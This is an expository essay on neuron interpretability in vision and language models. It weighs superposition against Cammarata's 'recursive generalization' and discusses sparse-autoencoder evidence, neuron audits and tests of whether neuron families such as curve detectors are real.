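Olah and colleagues had an explanation for neurons like 4e:55, which they called superposition. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Four neurons can carry six features this way:

| Feature in the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
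|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Violin | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Dog's ear | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lettering | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Railings | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Neuron 1 fires for cat faces, car fronts and violins, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. A later neuron can still detect car fronts by adding neurons 1 and 3 and subtracting 10. It outputs 10 for a car front and 0 for each of the other features. The scheme fails when features appear together. A violin beside a dog's ear makes all four neurons fire, so a later neuron for any of the six features would output 10. Superposition therefore suits features that seldom occur in the same place. With 100 neurons, pairs of neurons could represent 4,950 features.

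Olah and colleagues' evidence was a single circuit. Layer 4c of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Its signal goes to several neurons in the next layer that seem to be mainly dog detectors, and that layer has no equally pure car neuron. They suggested that sharing neurons in this way left others free for more important work, and that the network could separate cars from dogs again later as long as the two rarely appeared together.

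Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one possible reason for it, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Suppose dogs produce activations of 10 and 5 in two neurons, and cars produce 5 and 10. Both neurons respond to dogs and cars, but there are as many neurons as features, so finding a polysemantic neuron is not enough to establish superposition.

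Cammarata now rejects the car circuit as evidence that the network stores cars among dog neurons. The two researchers who found the circuit had published no other example, and Cammarata never saw another. If the network did store cars this way, some later part of it would have to recover the car from that particular combination of neurons, and Cammarata says that nothing does. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons respond to any object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. This includes cars seen head-on as well as dogs, and the signal then goes on to both car and dog neurons.

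A side view of a car would help test this reading against the older one. It shows the wheels and windows clearly, so it should excite the car neuron in 4c. The next layer's neurons should also respond to it if they simply store "car", but much less if they detect things that face the camera.

### Growth by small steps

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition: during training, a neuron that responds to one thing begins to respond to something similar, then to something similar to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 illustrates the idea with a neuron for rapeseed flowers that comes to respond to other yellow things, then round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the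 neuron polysemantic.

Under superposition, the network could have packed its features in many equally good ways, so you can learn almost nothing from which things share a neuron. Under recursive generalization, the things that share a neuron are linked by a path from each to the next. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original design, which still produces messy late layers, and followed the least legible neurons as they developed. These neurons began responding to things related to those they already responded to, rather than to random things.

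A person can find a path between almost any two things if the steps are small enough. The annotators of BERT's sentences found patterns even in groups chosen by random mixtures of neurons. A path proposed after the fact therefore needs a control, such as asking people to connect things taken from two different neurons. Records from training are much better evidence because they show the order in which the neuron began responding to each thing. If the neuron responded to "diy" before it responded to "do it yourself", and the opposite order never occurs, the path is not just something a person made up afterwards.

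For someone writing a label, the reason for a neuron's extra responses matters less than their number. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 crops, of which 60 show rapeseed, 25 other yellow things, 10 balls and 5 broccoli. The label "rapeseed" is 60 percent reliable whether the responses to the other 40 crops built up by small steps or by chance. The reason does affect what the researcher should do next, because a neuron whose responses built up by steps may have a better, broader label, while no better label exists for a random bundle.

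### Making the network smaller

Cammarata also trained altered versions of InceptionV1. In the original, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In versions with ordinary changes that help deep layers learn, 99 to 100 percent were, even though the network's size and training images stayed the same. Cammarata concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for why the late layers looked hard to interpret.

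The altered networks covered a 300-fold range of sizes. If neurons come to respond to unrelated things when a network has too few of them, the smallest networks should have been the hardest to interpret. Cammarata found the neurons interpretable at every size, but less specific in the smaller networks. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. In a harsher version of the test, Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, in place of ten curve neurons with different orientations, and two others covered most kinds of round shape.

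The experiment is good because the rival explanations predict different outcomes, but layer 3b may not be the best place for it. Superposition works when features rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs. Curves, textures and boundaries occur together in nearly every photograph, so packing them into shared neurons would cause constant mistakes. A network might therefore avoid superposition in 3b even if it used it elsewhere. Cutting a late layer to ten neurons would be a stronger test of Cammarata's view.

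How interpretable a network appears also depends on the test. Cammarata finds that better-designed networks are easier to read, but the original InceptionV1 was the easiest by the automatic score of Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel. Part of the difference may be that their score covered whole networks and only the extremes of each neuron's activation, while Cammarata's figure is for the last layer. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

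### The missing curve detectors

If features are patterns across neurons, a researcher needs a way to find the patterns. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the first one's activations from a long list of learned patterns. At each position in a picture,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations in a layer, each d is a pattern across its neurons, each f is the strength of the corresponding pattern, and b is a constant. Training penalizes the total strength, so only a few patterns tend to be active at a time. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding does the same with patches of photographs. Researchers call the patterns features, and there are usually several times as many features as neurons.

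Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this tool to the network's first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. It split one second-layer neuron, which the researchers who sorted the early layers could not place in any group, into features for gradual changes of brightness in several directions, for colour contrast and for complex Gabor patterns. This neuron matters to the edge label because both edges and gradual changes of brightness activate it. In 3b, the tool split a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side into a detector for boundaries in general and one for furry boundaries.

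*Curve Detectors* had found gaps in the range of orientations that the curve neurons cover. When Gorton repeated the test with drawn curves, some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others filled several of the gaps. A group of curve features therefore covers the range of orientations more completely than the group of curve neurons does.

A feature that fills a gap need not be an invention of the autoencoder. Suppose one curve neuron prefers 0 degrees, another prefers 60 degrees, and a double curve neuron responds to both 30 and 200 degrees. Each responds with 10 at a preferred angle and 3 at an angle 30 degrees away. Here is the sum of the three, with a bias of −13 for a later neuron that reads it:

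| Angle of the curve | 0° neuron | 60° neuron | Double curve neuron | Sum | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 30° | 3 | 3 | 10 | 16 | 3 |
| 60° | 0 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 200° | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The later neuron responds only at 30 degrees, although none of its inputs does. The layer therefore contains the information for a 30-degree curve detector. The network has such a detector in a stronger sense only if some later neuron combines the three inputs in this way. Cammarata raised the same issue about the cars among the dog neurons, and settling it requires evidence from the outgoing weights in both cases.

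Gorton also looked at a double curve neuron. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The peak activation of the double-curve feature fell, and the peak activations of the two single-curve features rose.

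We would expect this from the way the penalty works. Suppose the double neuron and a left-hand neighbour both output 10 for a left curve, and the double neuron and a right-hand neighbour both output 10 for a right curve. With one pattern per neuron, either curve requires two strengths of 10, a total of 20. With a pattern that joins the double neuron to its left-hand neighbour, the left curve requires a single strength of about 14. The penalty therefore favours splitting any neuron that regularly fires with different neurons on different images, and a stronger penalty favours it more. The double neuron really does fire with different neighbours for the two curves, but it doesn't follow that later layers treat the curves differently.

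Gorton presents these cases as examples and doesn't systematically defend the general trend. 高 reports that Cammarata found nearly the opposite: the features' responses were several times broader than the original neurons'. If that holds for the early layers too, Gorton's cleaner features would be exceptions. It would be fairer to measure the response widths of all the neurons and features in the same layer, using the same drawings, than to rely on examples from either side.

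### Evidence from language models

Much of the recent evidence that neurons have few jobs comes from language models. In an audit of one, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activations as separate "poles", so a neuron with one job on each side counts as two clean poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A similar count for 4e:55 would list V shapes and round shapes separately. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly at stories of other voyages and at steam engines.

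Tigges and colleagues tested the idea in more measurable ways on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that a router sends each token to a few of the model's many blocks of neurons. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in those blocks to zero for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then studied individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. From a description alone, another model could:

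- tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy;
- simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73 percent of the damage from removing it, counting only damage that a simulation could undo;
- write text that excited the neuron more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the most demanding of these and the most direct test of whether an edge label is enough, because the description has to replace the neuron while the network runs. If removing an edge neuron from InceptionV1 lowered accuracy on fences by ten points, and a program that only marked vertical edges restored seven of those points when put in its place, the label would explain most of what the neuron contributes to that task.

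The 95 percent accuracy is less impressive for rare events. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 passages in 100,000, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time both on those passages and on the rest. It finds 95 of the 100 but also wrongly picks 4,995 of the others, so only about one in fifty of its choices is correct. The third result, like a synthesized image, concerns extreme activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and claim that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions. Shone and Dunlap's results are compatible with this, since they rarely saw a neuron add two unrelated concepts at once.

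The most detailed criticism so far concerns sparsity, the finding that a few strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model and left one always-active block untouched. With that block included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the rise in error within 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

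In two other mixture-of-experts models, some of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, because a neuron looks specialised if it only receives similar tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. A vision neuron could also look specialised if it were tested only on crops chosen for their clear edges.

These results make it harder to believe that a person could follow everything a large model does with a token. They are weaker evidence about whether each neuron has one job, since 286,000 neurons could each do something simple. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90 percent estimate.

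Other researchers doubt the larger conclusions, though none of the objections reported here is about whether 4e:55 detects V shapes. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

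Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. Linsefors expects something like superposition in a language model's residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in its neurons, because overlapping patterns everywhere would create too much noise. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, but it has the 32 compressed channels between layers 3a and 3b. If the argument carries over to vision networks, those channels are the likelier place for overlapping patterns, and the edge and curve neurons on either side could be mostly free of them.

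### What would make a group real

A neuron with two jobs is also hard to group, since somebody has to decide whether a double curve neuron, for example, belongs to the curve group, a group of its own, or both.

In 2020, researchers sorted InceptionV1's 1,056 early neurons into families, which they described as ad hoc collections of features that seemed similar to them. They suspected that some families were real, but regarded many as categories of convenience or had little confidence in them. Some neurons in layer 3b fit no family because they were no longer simple but not yet specific to any object. The researchers still thought the sorting was worthwhile, as Mendeleev's arrangement of the elements was before anyone could explain it. They left open whether the families reflect natural clusters.

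One sign of a natural cluster would be a gap in the neurons' tuning. To find one, we can divide each neuron's response to a thin line by its response to a step, as proposed in the section on drawn stimuli, and look for clusters near 1 and 2. We need to look at the ratios themselves, because a clustering program asked for two groups will return two whether or not they exist. If the ratios spread evenly from 1 to 2, the best split, at 1.5, produces an "edge" group averaging 1.25 and a "line" group averaging 1.75, and accounts for 75 percent of the variance even though there is no gap. If the neurons form two clumps, centred on 1.1 and 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1 each, the split accounts for 94 percent. The baseline for judging a split is therefore 75 percent rather than zero.

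A group of neurons can be real even if its members vary continuously, as long as they all follow one rule. Curve neurons vary continuously in orientation, but the name "curve detector" still works because it covers the whole range. Olah and colleagues similarly define a family as features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. Gabor filters also vary continuously in phase. The name "Gabor filter" covers every phase, but "edge detector" covers only part of the range, with no natural boundary.

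Comparing the neurons' wiring is a stricter test of whether they follow one rule. If the members of a curve group differ only in orientation, rotating the grid of one neuron's incoming weights and replacing each input neuron with its rotated counterpart should give another member's weights. A researcher could then put the rotated copy in that member's place in the network. If the copy produces nearly the same activations on photographs, the two neurons work the same way apart from orientation. Wiring can also reveal differences within a group that looks uniform, as it did when it distinguished the boundary neurons in 3b from edge neurons. For example, a neuron fed by colour-contrast filters may respond to the same red and green border as one fed by Gabor filters.

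The connections between neurons sometimes suggest groups that no one would have thought to draw by hand. In InceptionV1 and other vision networks, Gabor filters in the first layer almost always come in pairs, each the negative of the other. There is more reason to treat such a pair as a unit than to treat "all the vertical filters" as one, because the complex Gabor neurons in the second layer use the two filters in a pair together.

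A third kind of evidence is that the same group appears in other networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They also saw a couple of these low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal, and pointed out that neurons in two networks can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing. For example, a neuron for fur and a neuron for dogs' bodies would often fire at the same photographs.

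When the same people sort the neurons of every network, they may also find an edge group in each one because they are looking for it. A fairer test would match neurons by their activations, without using the labels. Suppose two networks each have 64 neurons in the first layer, and researchers have independently put 12 neurons in each network's edge group. For each of the first network's 12, a program finds the neuron in the second network whose activations on the same photographs are most similar. If the groups had nothing in common, about 2 of the 12 matches would fall in the second network's edge group. If 11 do, the edge group recurs. If the matches are divided between edge and line neurons, only the broader family of oriented filters recurs.

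The original 3b has ten curve neurons, but Cammarata's ten-neuron version has a single neuron for curves and rings. The small version still responds to curves, but it has no group of curve neurons. How finely a network divides a feature among its neurons evidently depends on how many neurons are available, so the number of edge detectors in a layer depends partly on the layer's size.

A category of convenience is harmless as a catalogue heading, but it becomes a problem when a result depends on which neurons it includes, as in the ablation test. If the twelve vertical-edge neurons are those with a line-to-step ratio below 1.2, the researcher can repeat the test with a limit of 1.1, which might leave seven neurons, and with 1.4, which might admit nineteen. Suppose removing seven or twelve neurons hardly affects the network's recognition of upright fences, but removing nineteen ruins it. The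 extra seven, which respond more strongly to lines relative to steps than the other twelve do, could be responsible, or the network could have compensated for the smaller removals by using neurons that were still in place. To find out, the researcher would have to remove only those seven.
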